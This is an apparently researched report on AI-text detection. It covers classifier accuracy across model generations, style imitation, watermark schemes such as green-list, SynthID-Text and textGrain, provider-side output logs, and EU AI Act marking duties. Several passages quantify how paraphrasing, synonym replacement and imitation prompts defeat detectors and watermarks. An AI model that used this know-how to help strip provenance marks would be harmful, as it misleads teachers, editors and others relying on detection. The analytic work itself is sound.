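In the "crucial" example, the model uses the word twice as often as people do, so R is 2, and changing half of the choices in the right way would hide the difference. If the class also includes someone who uses "crucial" 16% of the time, R falls to 1.25 and changing 20% of the choices is enough. Longer texts then don't help the detector, because the altered text has exactly the same distribution as that person's writing. An editor would need to know both distributions to reach this limit, so ordinary editing should be less effective. But the detector has the same problem, because Li and colleagues' optimal test requires knowing the class of human writers and the share of altered tokens, and usually neither is known.

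## How well detectors recognise familiar and unfamiliar models

The earliest detectors had to recognise only one known model. In 2019 OpenAI trained a classifier on the output of its own GPT-2, and another group built Grover, which could both generate fake news articles and detect them. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) credits Grover with showing that the best generators were also the best detectors.

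These detectors did not work well on later models. In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's old classifier on several versions of newer models. Its average AUROC was 0.69 for GPT-4 and 0.31 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the classifier usually rated Gemini's text as more human than human writing. OpenAI released a general-purpose classifier for AI text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July, citing its low accuracy.

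Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* how much a classifier's accuracy depends on which models its makers can sample. They had 13 models continue the openings of news articles. A classifier trained on text from all 13 was 88.2% accurate at telling GPT-4's text from human text. Without samples from GPT-4 and one Llama model, it was still 84.6% accurate, because it had learned from GPT-3, a close relative of GPT-4. When they trained it on only the eleven models other than GPT-3 and GPT-4, accuracy fell to 42.7%, which is worse than guessing.

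### How Pangram trains its classifier

Pangram's method is a good example of how companies now build classifiers:

1. The company collects human texts. Most detector makers use texts from before 2022, because nobody can guarantee that later web pages are free of AI writing, as Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, point out.
2. A leading model writes a counterpart to each text, such as a school essay in the style of a ninth grader.
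3. An existing language model reads the texts and gives each a score s between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that AI texts score high and human texts score low.
4. The company chooses a cut-off using human texts that it kept out of the training.
5. It searches for texts that the classifier gets wrong, adds them to the training data and trains again.

The standard form of step 3 minimises a total penalty. An AI text with score s adds −ln s to the penalty, and a human text adds −ln(1 − s). An AI text that scores 0.9 therefore adds about 0.1, while one that scores 0.1 adds about 2.3, so training concentrates on the worst mistakes. Pangram uses a more complicated version that also estimates how much AI contributed to a text.

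Pangram never told its classifier which words or habits to look for, or which model wrote which text. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026), written by three Pangram employees, investigates what the classifier learned. The researchers gave it texts from 26 versions of models in six families and recorded the 5,120 numbers it computes for a text at each stage of processing. A simple second classifier could identify the right family from these numbers 91% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

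Masrour and colleagues' result suggests that the classifier learns patterns specific to particular model families as well as the general "smell" of AI text that Spero described to McKenzie. However, version 3.2 separated the families less clearly than version 3.1 did and was still better at telling AI text from human text, so the classifier may not need to tell the families apart.

Step 5 is called *hard-negative mining* when the errors are human texts that the classifier wrongly flags. Pangram also retrains on AI texts that it misses, including the output of many humanizers. Spero put Pangram's accuracy at 90% to 95% on humanized text, compared with more than 99% on text straight from Claude.

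### Plain prompts to familiar models

Independent tests support premise 4 when people use well-known models in an ordinary way. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews of products and restaurants. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage with the same content and structure but different wording, for a total of 7,968 AI texts.

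Pangram's AUROC was at least 0.9979 for every combination of model and genre. Two other commercial detectors, Originality.ai and GPTZero, had lowest scores of 0.984 and 0.96. All three did worst on restaurant reviews, which are short. An open-source classifier trained on GPT-2's output scored between 0.40 and 0.78. Pangram was the only detector that could keep its false-positive rate to 0.5% without missing many more AI texts.

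Jabarian and Imas declare no conflicts of interest, but their test was fairly easy. The novels were all published before 2000, and their prose may be unusually easy to tell from a modern assistant's. Masrour and colleagues list books from the same online library, along with news and product reviews, among the sources of Pangram's training data. If that was already true in 2025, both the genres and the kind of model were familiar to Pangram. In part of the comparison, Jabarian and Imas also set each detector's cut-off using the same texts they used to measure its errors, which makes every detector look slightly better than it is.

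Epoch AI's June 2026 test used newer models and each detector's normal settings. Epoch AI collected five passages of about 500 words from each of 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote on similar subjects from short prompts such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Pangram missed none of the 297 resulting texts, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

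Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 495 human passages. That result is still compatible with a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, so the test is too small to confirm Pangram's claim of one in ten thousand. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They ran Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it flagged one. The 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate on such abstracts is 0.0005% to 0.11%, which includes the 0.01% that Pangram claims.

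### Asking a model to imitate an author

Epoch AI also had the same three models write in a particular author's style. Each model read the author's five passages and then wrote a new piece on a subject of its own choice. The plain prompts described above used the same subjects, so the two sets of AI texts differ mainly in style.

| Detector | Human passages flagged (of 495) | Plain-prompt texts missed (of 297) | Imitations missed (of 297) | Scientific imitations missed (of 99) |
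|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 (10%) | 25 (25%) |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 (11%) | 24 (24%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 (18%) | 29 (29%) |

Pangram's miss rate also varied by model. It missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations but only 4 of Claude's. For these figures, Epoch AI counted texts that a detector judged to be part human and part AI as misses. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's overall miss rate for imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%.

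All the missed texts came from three leading models that the detectors catch almost every time when the prompt is plain, so having few providers does not guarantee few writing styles. Imitating a style takes no technical skill, since a student only has to paste in a few old essays. However, Epoch AI's authors were well known and their work may have been in the models' training data, so an unknown student's style could be harder to copy.

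Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, found the same weakness in classifiers they trained. They tried six kinds of prompt, including ones that asked the model to reason step by step or to criticise and revise its own draft. A classifier trained on text from one kind of prompt usually worked well on text from the others, but accuracy dropped to between 80% and 89% for a prompt that contained three human texts as examples.

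Epoch AI does not explain why scientific imitations are so hard to detect. Scientific conventions may limit a writer's choices and so leave fewer signs of AI authorship, but Huang and colleagues found plenty of these signs even in mathematics. They removed a passage from a mathematical paper, gave a model the rest and asked it to fill the gap in the paper's style. With its normal settings, Pangram 4 caught 69% of the ordinary prose that leading models wrote this way and 32% of their proofs. A classifier that Huang and colleagues trained on such passages caught 92% of the prose and 88% of the proofs, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

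Part of the difference comes from Pangram's cautious cut-off. When Huang and colleagues reset it to allow the same false-positive rate, Pangram caught 87% of the prose and 66% of the proofs. The remaining gap suggests that Pangram had too little training on this kind of writing, which its makers had left out of their own evaluation. More training on imitations might similarly reduce the misses that Epoch AI found, though new styles to learn can appear even when no provider releases a new model.

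### New generations of models

Some institutions already act on detectors' results. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to screen one category of submissions in 2026 and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review. Nakajima and Mizuno examined how well such screening continues to work when providers release new models.

Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in a general scientific journal and had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, dating from June 2023 to August 2026, rewrite them. They then trained classifiers on different selections of the rewrites, always with a false-positive rate of 1%. A classifier trained on the version it was judging typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. They also trained classifiers only on earlier versions from the same company as the version being judged, as happens when a new model has just come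 out.

| Version tested | Rewrites caught after training on earlier versions only |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 85.5% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 26.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer (Meta) | 3.8% |

For 18 of the 20 model versions that had a predecessor in the study, the classifier caught at least 85% of the text. The rate fell below 85% for GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, Meta's first open-weight model in its Muse family.

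When Nakajima and Mizuno tested every classifier on every version, detection depended more on a model's generation than on its maker. A classifier trained only on a late-2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, but one trained only on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company. In the other direction, classifiers trained on versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. So even with a single provider, detectors would have a new source to learn whenever the provider changed its style.

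Classifiers for one version of a model probably do worse on another version because the two differ in vocabulary. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each version used each word, using a measure that is 0 for identical word frequencies and 1 for texts with no words in common. The more two versions differed, the worse a classifier for one did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their predecessors. The correlation fits the theoretical result that a detector's success on an unfamiliar model depends on the distance between that model and the closest one it was trained on.

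Pangram 3.3.2, a commercial classifier trained on far more data, also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. That version was already in use in June 2026, before Muse-Glimmer came out, so it was presumably not trained on the model's text. These rewrites of human abstracts are probably harder to detect than texts that a model writes from scratch, but a journal that used Pangram that summer would still have missed most abstracts that authors rewrote with Muse-Glimmer. Pangram has reported correctly flagging a short story by Claude Mythos Preview, another new model, but one story is not enough to estimate a miss rate.

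### One classifier for all models, or one for each

In practice, training a separate classifier for each model produces too many false alarms, even if every model has its own writing patterns.

Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 of their classifiers on each abstract and flagged it if any one of them did. This caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites. But it also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts, although each classifier alone flagged only 1%. If the classifiers' errors had been independent, the rate would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%, so they made some of the same mistakes.

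Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026) got a worse result with 21 models in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*. They expected a model to be especially good at recognising its own text, so they turned each of 20 open-weight models into a detector of itself and added one detector for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. Together, the 21 detectors caught 98.8% of AI texts but classified only 71.3% of all texts correctly. The published figures imply that the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of human texts. With six detectors, one per model family, accuracy rose to 80.6% and the implied false-positive rate fell to about 38%.

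A single classifier trained on text from all 21 models correctly labelled 99.6% of individual tokens. This figure is not directly comparable with the results for the groups of detectors, which Gromadzki and colleagues scored on whole texts. The specialised detectors also had a harder task, since each had to reject text by other models as well as by people. Still, Pu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023, when one classifier trained on all their models was 88.0% accurate on news, compared with 81.1% for a vote among separate classifiers.

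Raising the cut-offs solves much of the problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno adjusted their 23 classifiers together to keep false alarms near 1%, the group still caught 99.3% of a typical version's rewrites. This is good evidence for the theoretical claim that a detector loses little accuracy by covering many known models. However, the group missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, and the single classifier trained on all 23 versions, including Muse-Glimmer, missed 33.8% of them.

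### Why the results conflict

Other studies of unfamiliar models have produced both much better and much worse results. In *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026), a classifier trained only on text from GPT-3.5 and Llama detected all of the Claude texts. In a University of Waterloo thesis, *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, David (2026) examined successive generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models and concluded that the probability test Binoculars fails on newer ones.

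Some of the conflict comes from how researchers measure success. The classifier in *DeBERTa-Sentinel* wrongly flagged 3.07% of human texts, or about 28 of 900. At a stricter cut-off, it would probably have missed some of Claude's texts. AUROC can hide such misses. On text from familiar models, including texts altered to avoid detection, Liu and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 55% of AI texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Another detector, RADAR, had an AUROC of 0.828 and caught fewer than 1%.

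The age of the models also matters. Binoculars did well in Wong and colleagues' tests on private models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro. But it missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites by each model version that Nakajima and Mizuno tried, though rewriting may have made their test harder. *DeBERTa-Sentinel*'s success with Claude would make sense if the Claude texts came from a model of about the same generation as GPT-3.5 and Llama.

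Researchers also get different results because they train on different texts. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built classifiers from 30 text features, such as sentence count and variety of vocabulary. They trained them on two public collections, one with many literary texts and the other with more encyclopaedia articles, forum posts and instructions. Depending on the collection, the classifiers missed 23.25% or 3.42% of GPT-5.2's texts, and 0.76% or 3.51% of DeepSeek V3.2's. The features that mattered most also differed between the collections, which suggests that the classifiers had partly learned the peculiarities of each collection instead of general signs of AI writing.

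More training data can make a classifier worse at recognising new models. Liu and colleagues trained one version of their detector on ordinary AI texts and another on a larger set that included disguised ones. The larger set raised the AUROC from 0.836 to 0.979 on familiar models, but lowered it from 0.854 to 0.815 on versions of GPT-4o that were in neither training set.

A detector can lose more accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of text than on an unfamiliar model. Xia and colleagues trained classifiers on seven models and four kinds of text. Most classifiers were fairly accurate on an unfamiliar model, although those trained on Alibaba's Qwen or the Korean model Solar did badly on Llama. But classifiers trained on scientific abstracts were only 57% accurate on news articles by the same model, where guessing would give 50%. Those trained on product reviews did much better on news. Xia and colleagues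 looked for a single feature, such as verb tense or pronoun use, that could explain the failures across kinds of text. None remained significant after they corrected for testing 80 features.

GPT-5's texts have been hard to detect for detectors of different kinds. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) describes a detector that measures how much the transitions between sentences vary. It works on models whose transitions vary more than usual, but GPT-5's are unusually uniform. Adding GPT-5's texts to the training data helped but did not solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno's classifiers, however, detected GPT-5's texts without difficulty once they had examples. A general classifier can learn other signs of a new model's text, while a detector that relies on one property can fail permanently if the model lacks it.

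### How quickly detectors can catch up

Detector makers can reply that an unfamiliar model does not stay unfamiliar for long. The most encouraging evidence comes from Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, who work at King's College London and the Wikimedia Foundation. They pass a suspect text through Llama 3, an open-weight model, and record the numbers it computes internally at the last token. If h is this list of numbers, the detector's score is

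s = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

where v is a list of weights learned from examples. They repeat this for each layer of the model and average the scores. Because Llama 3 has already learned a great deal about language, the detector only has to learn v. Between 10 and 100 examples were enough for it to come close to its best performance. At half a cent per answer, 100 AI texts would cost 50 cents.

The experiment with so few examples tested the detector only on the kind of text it had learned from. In a separate test with 1,500 training examples, the detector recognised text from an unfamiliar model with an average AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the model. But those models included GPT-4 and early versions of Llama and Mistral, which are now old. Quaremba and colleagues also do not report how much AI-written text the detector catches at a low false-positive rate.

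Nakajima and Mizuno's results are less encouraging. They trained a single classifier for all 23 versions on roughly 140 rewrites from each, which was not enough for it to recognise Muse-Glimmer reliably. Training it on all the available rewrites did not help, and it still missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's. A separate classifier for Muse-Glimmer caught nearly all of them, so the model's writing does have recognisable patterns. The single classifier had difficulty learning those patterns along with those of the other versions while keeping false alarms rare.

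Detector makers might also not need special training. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that leading language models, when asked to judge a text, almost never mistake human writing for AI. One of them costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1. Results this good are recent. The best result Baidya and colleagues got from such prompting was an AUROC of 0.909, with the older GPT-4o mini. The new models flag more of the recent articles that are supposed to be human, but some of those may be AI-written.

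Until a detector learns to recognise a new model, the loss in recall depends on how widely that model is used. Suppose that a detector catches 99% of text from models it knows, and that one provider's model writes 60% of all AI text. If the provider replaces it with a model whose text the detector catches only 3.8% of the time, as with Muse-Glimmer, overall recall drops to 41.9%. In a market with 24 equally popular models, the same change to one of them would lower recall only to 95%. Concentration makes it easier to learn each new model, but one release can cause a detector to miss most AI text for a while. The drop would be more gradual if users moved to the new model over several months than if the provider switched everyone at once.

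## Watermarks and records kept by providers

A classifier can learn a new model's style only after the classifier's developers have collected samples of the model's writing, and the tests on Muse-Glimmer suggest how much text it may miss until then. A provider can watermark its model's output, or keep a record of everything the model writes, from the day of release. Both methods depend on providers' cooperation, which is easier to get when there are only a few of them.

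### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed one of the first watermarks for modern language models in 2023. Their scheme leaves the model's parameters alone and changes only how the program picks each token. As *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2024) summarises it, the program divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list and slightly favours the green tokens:

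1. The program feeds the previous token and a secret key into a random number generator.
2. The generator puts a share γ of the vocabulary, such as half, on the green list and the rest on the red list.
3. The program multiplies the probability of each green token by e^δ, where δ sets the strength of the watermark, and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. It samples a token as usual, then makes new lists for the next one.

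Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens in a text, without the model or the prompt. In an unmarked text of T tokens, about γT are green by chance. If the actual count is g, the detector's score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which measures the surplus of green tokens in standard deviations.

Suppose that γ is ½, δ is 1, and the model writes a 200-token paragraph. Where it has an even choice between green and red words, it picks green 73% of the time. It has hardly any choice for other tokens, so assume that 128 of the 200, or 64%, turn out green. An unmarked paragraph would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z is 28/7.07, or 4.0. Fewer than one unmarked text in 10,000 would score that high. A 50-token reply that is also 64% green has a z of only 2.0, which about 3% of unmarked replies would reach by chance.

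This calculation needs no samples of human writing. People who don't know the key choose green words about half the time, however formal or machine-like their prose, as long as the detector counts each repeated phrase only once. A classifier's false-positive rate, by contrast, can be much higher for some writers than for others.

Editing weakens the mark quickly, because each token's colour depends on the token before it. If someone replaces a quarter of the words in the weather paragraph, only 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of the neighbouring pairs remain unchanged. The expected surplus falls from 28 green tokens to about 16, and z falls to 2.2, a score that more than 1% of unmarked texts would reach. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* points out that changing every other token makes the detector fail completely. It proposes a simpler scheme with a single green list for the whole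 text, so that changing a token affects only that token's colour.

The green list also slightly distorts the model's choices. If the model would pick one of two words 90% of the time and the other 10%, the settings above raise the rarer word's probability to about 12%, averaged over all possible keys.

### How SynthID-Text chooses among likely words

Google DeepMind designed SynthID-Text to avoid this distortion. It belongs to a family of methods that replace the random numbers used in sampling with numbers computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude, traces these methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI.

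SynthID-Text chooses each word by a knockout tournament. In a version with one round, the program draws two candidates using the model's probabilities. It uses the key and the preceding words to assign every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. It then picks the candidate with the higher score, or picks at random if the scores are tied.

If "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50% and the key favours "grey", then "grey" appears 75% of the time, because it is chosen unless both candidates are "overcast". After different words, the same key might favour "overcast" just as strongly, and on average each word keeps its 50%. The average also stays the same when the probabilities are unequal. A word with a probability of 10% rises to 19% when the scores favour it, falls to 1% when they favour its rival and stays at 10% in a tie, which averages to exactly 10%.

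More rounds make the watermark stronger. Three rounds require eight candidates, and each round has its own set of scores. Thirty rounds would require a billion candidates, so a practical program directly calculates each word's probability of winning. To test a text, the detector calculates each word's score in every round. These scores average about 0.5 in unmarked text and more in marked text, because high-scoring words tend to win.

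The tournament has no effect when the next word is certain. In Anthropic's example, the only right word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" is "Mathematica". Every candidate is then the same word, so the winner carries no signal. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker watermark than prose with many interchangeable words. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) also found that detection accuracy drops sharply after even light paraphrasing or translation.

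### Searching a provider's stored outputs

Paraphrasing does less damage if the provider compares meaning instead of counting words. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues proposed that providers store every answer with its embedding, the list of numbers that represents its content. To check a suspect text, the provider computes its embedding and looks for the closest one in the store. A close match suggests that the model wrote the text or an earlier version of it. With 15 million stored answers, the method caught 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written ones. It also works on passages where the model has no choice of words for a watermark to influence.

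A large provider would have to search far more than 15 million answers. If a billion weekly users each received ten answers a week, the store would grow by 520 billion answers a year. The text alone would take up about a million gigabytes, which such a company could afford to store. Coincidental matches would be harder to manage. If each stored answer had a one-in-a-trillion chance of resembling an unrelated human text, about 41% of human texts would match at least one answer after a year. The provider would need a much stricter similarity cut-off, particularly for subjects such as photosynthesis, on which thousands of students and chatbots write nearly the same paragraph.

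The more serious problem is privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal disputes, and this method works only if the provider keeps the answers. A thief could steal the archive, or a court could order the provider to hand it over. Even a search tool that answers only yes or no could reveal that a confidential draft had passed through the chatbot. A watermark such as Anthropic's avoids these risks because it contains no information about the user or the conversation. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* lists privacy and the need for developers to cooperate among the practical obstacles to provider-side detection.

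A provider could also run a suspect text through its own models and measure how well they predict it. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, rejects this as too expensive and too prone to false alarms. A person is much more likely to accidentally write like Claude than to reproduce a watermark.

### Why providers hesitate to mark alone

Users gain little from having their text marked, and some lose by it. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay would prefer an unmarked one, and so might an employee who doesn't want colleagues to know how she wrote a report. If one provider marks its text and an equally good rival does not, these users have a reason to switch. A hypothetical provider with 100 million subscribers at $20 a month would lose $200 million a month if one in ten left. If all providers marked their text, these users would have no comparable unmarked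 service to switch to. Each provider may therefore be willing to mark its text, but only if the others do too.

OpenAI had to decide whether to watermark ChatGPT's text before any law required it. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, which drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal in August 2024, described a watermark and detector that had been ready for about a year. The company was divided over releasing them, and some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked their text.

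OpenAI gave other reasons for the delay. A spokesperson told TechCrunch (2024) that the method was technically promising, but that determined users could get around it and that it might disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers. Many of them presumably use ChatGPT to correct their English. These concerns are reasonable, and OpenAI could have held them sincerely while also worrying about revenue. But the commercial motive alone explains why a voluntary system was unlikely to cover the largest source of AI text.

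The later evidence on whether users leave is mixed. After Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, some subscribers said they were cancelling, according to a report cited in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (Masnick, 2026). Masnick also notes that Google had apparently already been doing something similar with Gemini's text. Gemini still passed a billion monthly users that month, so its watermark can't have driven many people away, though most users had probably never heard of it. Analysts at the research firm Gartner expect some workers to turn to AI tools their employers have not approved, according to ACS's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.

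### What European law requires

The European Union removed part of this problem by giving every provider in its market the same duty. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as artificial. The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2026).

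The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. A later regulation gave providers until 2 December for systems already on the market, which included most of the chatbots in use that summer (Ball 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that would be €300 million, comparable to the hypothetical loss of subscribers above.

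The Code of Practice turns the law's general wording into specific measures, and signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. A company that chooses other methods must show that they are adequate, and the European Commission leaves that assessment to the market surveillance authorities. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that signatories also commit to providing a way to detect their marks.

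An earlier draft put more weight on stored records. According to the blogger mvidmar, it said that "No single active marking technique suffices" and called for combining metadata, watermarks and central logs or fingerprints. The final version made the records optional. Its 200-token threshold for watermarks, about 150 words, exempts most comments, product reviews and short emails. The exemption makes statistical sense, since the 50-token reply in the green-list example was hard to tell from chance. But it also exempts much of the spam that detectors struggle with because it is so short.

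By September 2026, 95 organisations had signed the section for providers. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list, but the law still applies to anything they offer in the EU.

The signatories' share of AI text varies by market. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all signed, so the list covers the chatbots that most people use. On OpenRouter, however, only two of the eight developers behind the ten most-used models, OpenAI and Anthropic, were on the September list. Their models handled about 10% of the ten models' tokens. Other companies can run many of the remaining models themselves, which raises separate questions about who has to mark the text.

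### Anthropic's and OpenAI's watermarks

Anthropic and OpenAI have complied in quite different ways.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain, its own design |
| Chatbot text | Marked worldwide | Marked in the EU for eligible users |
| Text requested through the API | Marked by default | Marked only if the customer turns it on |
| Access to the detector | Eligible organisations and some business customers | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

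Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that supported its watermark in early December, including several released before August. The watermark also appears when customers use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the sampling settings. Users cannot turn it off, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*. Anthropic said in August that it marks text everywhere because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

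OpenAI was later to adopt a text watermark. Its June statement of support for the Code, *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), described marks for images but none for text. OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October, but *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The watermark covers ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex for eligible users in the EU. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose not to make it a global default to give itself "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

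This choice preserves the coordination problem outside Europe. An American student who dislikes Claude's watermark can switch to ChatGPT, which doesn't mark her essays. Since ChatGPT accounts for most chatbot referrals to university websites, it probably writes most of students' AI-written essays. Watermarks would identify few of the AI-written essays that American teachers receive, even if every teacher could use every detector.

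The two methods differ mainly in how far the key controls each choice. Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical report, explained textGrain to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, with a simplified example in which a model is equally likely to describe the weather as "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average over all keys is still 50%, and the model can write either word with any key.

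OpenAI limits the size of this shift with what it calls an entropy budget. Entropy, H, measures how much freedom the model has in choosing the next token. If I is the average amount of information that the key gives about that token, then, as *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) sets out, the method requires

I ≤ βH

where β is the fraction of the freedom that the watermark may use. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Shifting it to 70/30 uses 0.082 nats, or 12% of the total.

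The same number limits how much a detector can learn from the choice. By the method in the discussion of detection theory, a false-positive rate of at most 1% requires 4.6 nats of evidence. An average text reaches that after about 56 such choices if the detector knows the model's probabilities. If the key decided every choice completely, seven would be enough. OpenAI therefore gives up some detectability for more variety, which is why the paper's title calls textGrain harder to detect.

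OpenAI's own tests used a target false-positive rate of 1%.

| Text tested | Share in which the detector found the watermark |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | About 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | About 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, unedited | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 17% |

Rijo reports that detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics and other subjects with less freedom in word choice. Even under good conditions, the detector misses about one text in five at the Code's 200-token threshold.

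A false-positive rate of 1% is also high for use in schools. Suppose ChatGPT wrote all 100 AI-written essays in the earlier example of 1,000, with its watermark on. If each was 400 tokens long and the students submitted them unchanged, the detector would flag 92 of them and 9 honest essays. If the students had first replaced a quarter of the words, it would flag 17 AI-written essays and the same 9 honest ones, so about a third of the flagged essays would be honest. Pangram's classifier had a lower false-positive rate in every independent test described earlier. OpenAI could choose a stricter cut-off, but the detector would then miss more AI-written essays.

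### Other providers and the December deadline

Google had the earliest large-scale text watermark. According to mvidmar, it was the only company with one in production while the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency was still in draft. Google had already released the SynthID-Text software in 2024 so that other developers could add the watermark to their own models (Hugging Face, *Introducing SynthID Text*). In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) pointed to SynthID as part of how Google would meet its commitments.

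Mistral, the French developer, published a watermarking method on the day of the December deadline. *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is ten times stricter than OpenAI's target. The method uses several hidden keys so that repeated answers to the same prompt still vary. These results are for the published technique and don't show how much of the text from Mistral's products carries the watermark.

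Meta and Microsoft have said less about text. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) discusses photorealistic media and a research tool for recognising Meta AI's images. Researchers at Meta have also developed a text watermark, but that doesn't mean Meta's assistant uses one. When customers use Claude through Microsoft's cloud service, the output carries Anthropic's mark, and OpenAI is working on a similar arrangement with its cloud partners.

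xAI has been slower to mark text from its chatbot Grok, according to the Japanese company Timewell (2026). For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, there is no commitment under the Code to point to. They may mark some text in other ways, but a European teacher or editor has no announced detector of theirs to use.

The deadline therefore passed with several large providers marking text but almost no way for the public to check for the marks. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise …*, reported on 2 December that large companies were struggling to offer such checks. Aaronson told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

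Providers have some reason to restrict access to their watermark detectors. Someone who can test a text without limit can keep editing it until the watermark disappears. OpenAI also cites the risk of missed watermarks and false accusations. But the restrictions prevent outsiders from checking the published detection rates on ordinary text, and someone who receives a suspicious message usually can't test it for a watermark.

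### Does a watermark make the writing worse?

Anthropic's announcement provoked complaints about quality as well as privacy. Goedecke had argued in July that text, unlike an image, has no spare detail in which to hide a signal, so any watermark must make the text worse. The argument is true of a watermark that forces the model to use a particular word, but it is less convincing for SynthID-Text, because the model would have picked one of several likely words at random anyway.

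The strongest evidence that watermarks don't degrade AI writing comes from Google. DeepMind watermarked part of Gemini's traffic and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unmarked answers. It found no statistically significant difference, either in these ratings or when people compared the two kinds of answer side by side. Anthropic saw no effect in its internal tests, and OpenAI found no meaningful loss when it ran its Astra model on standard benchmarks with textGrain. All three companies have an interest in these results, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts also reject the claim that watermarks degrade AI writing.

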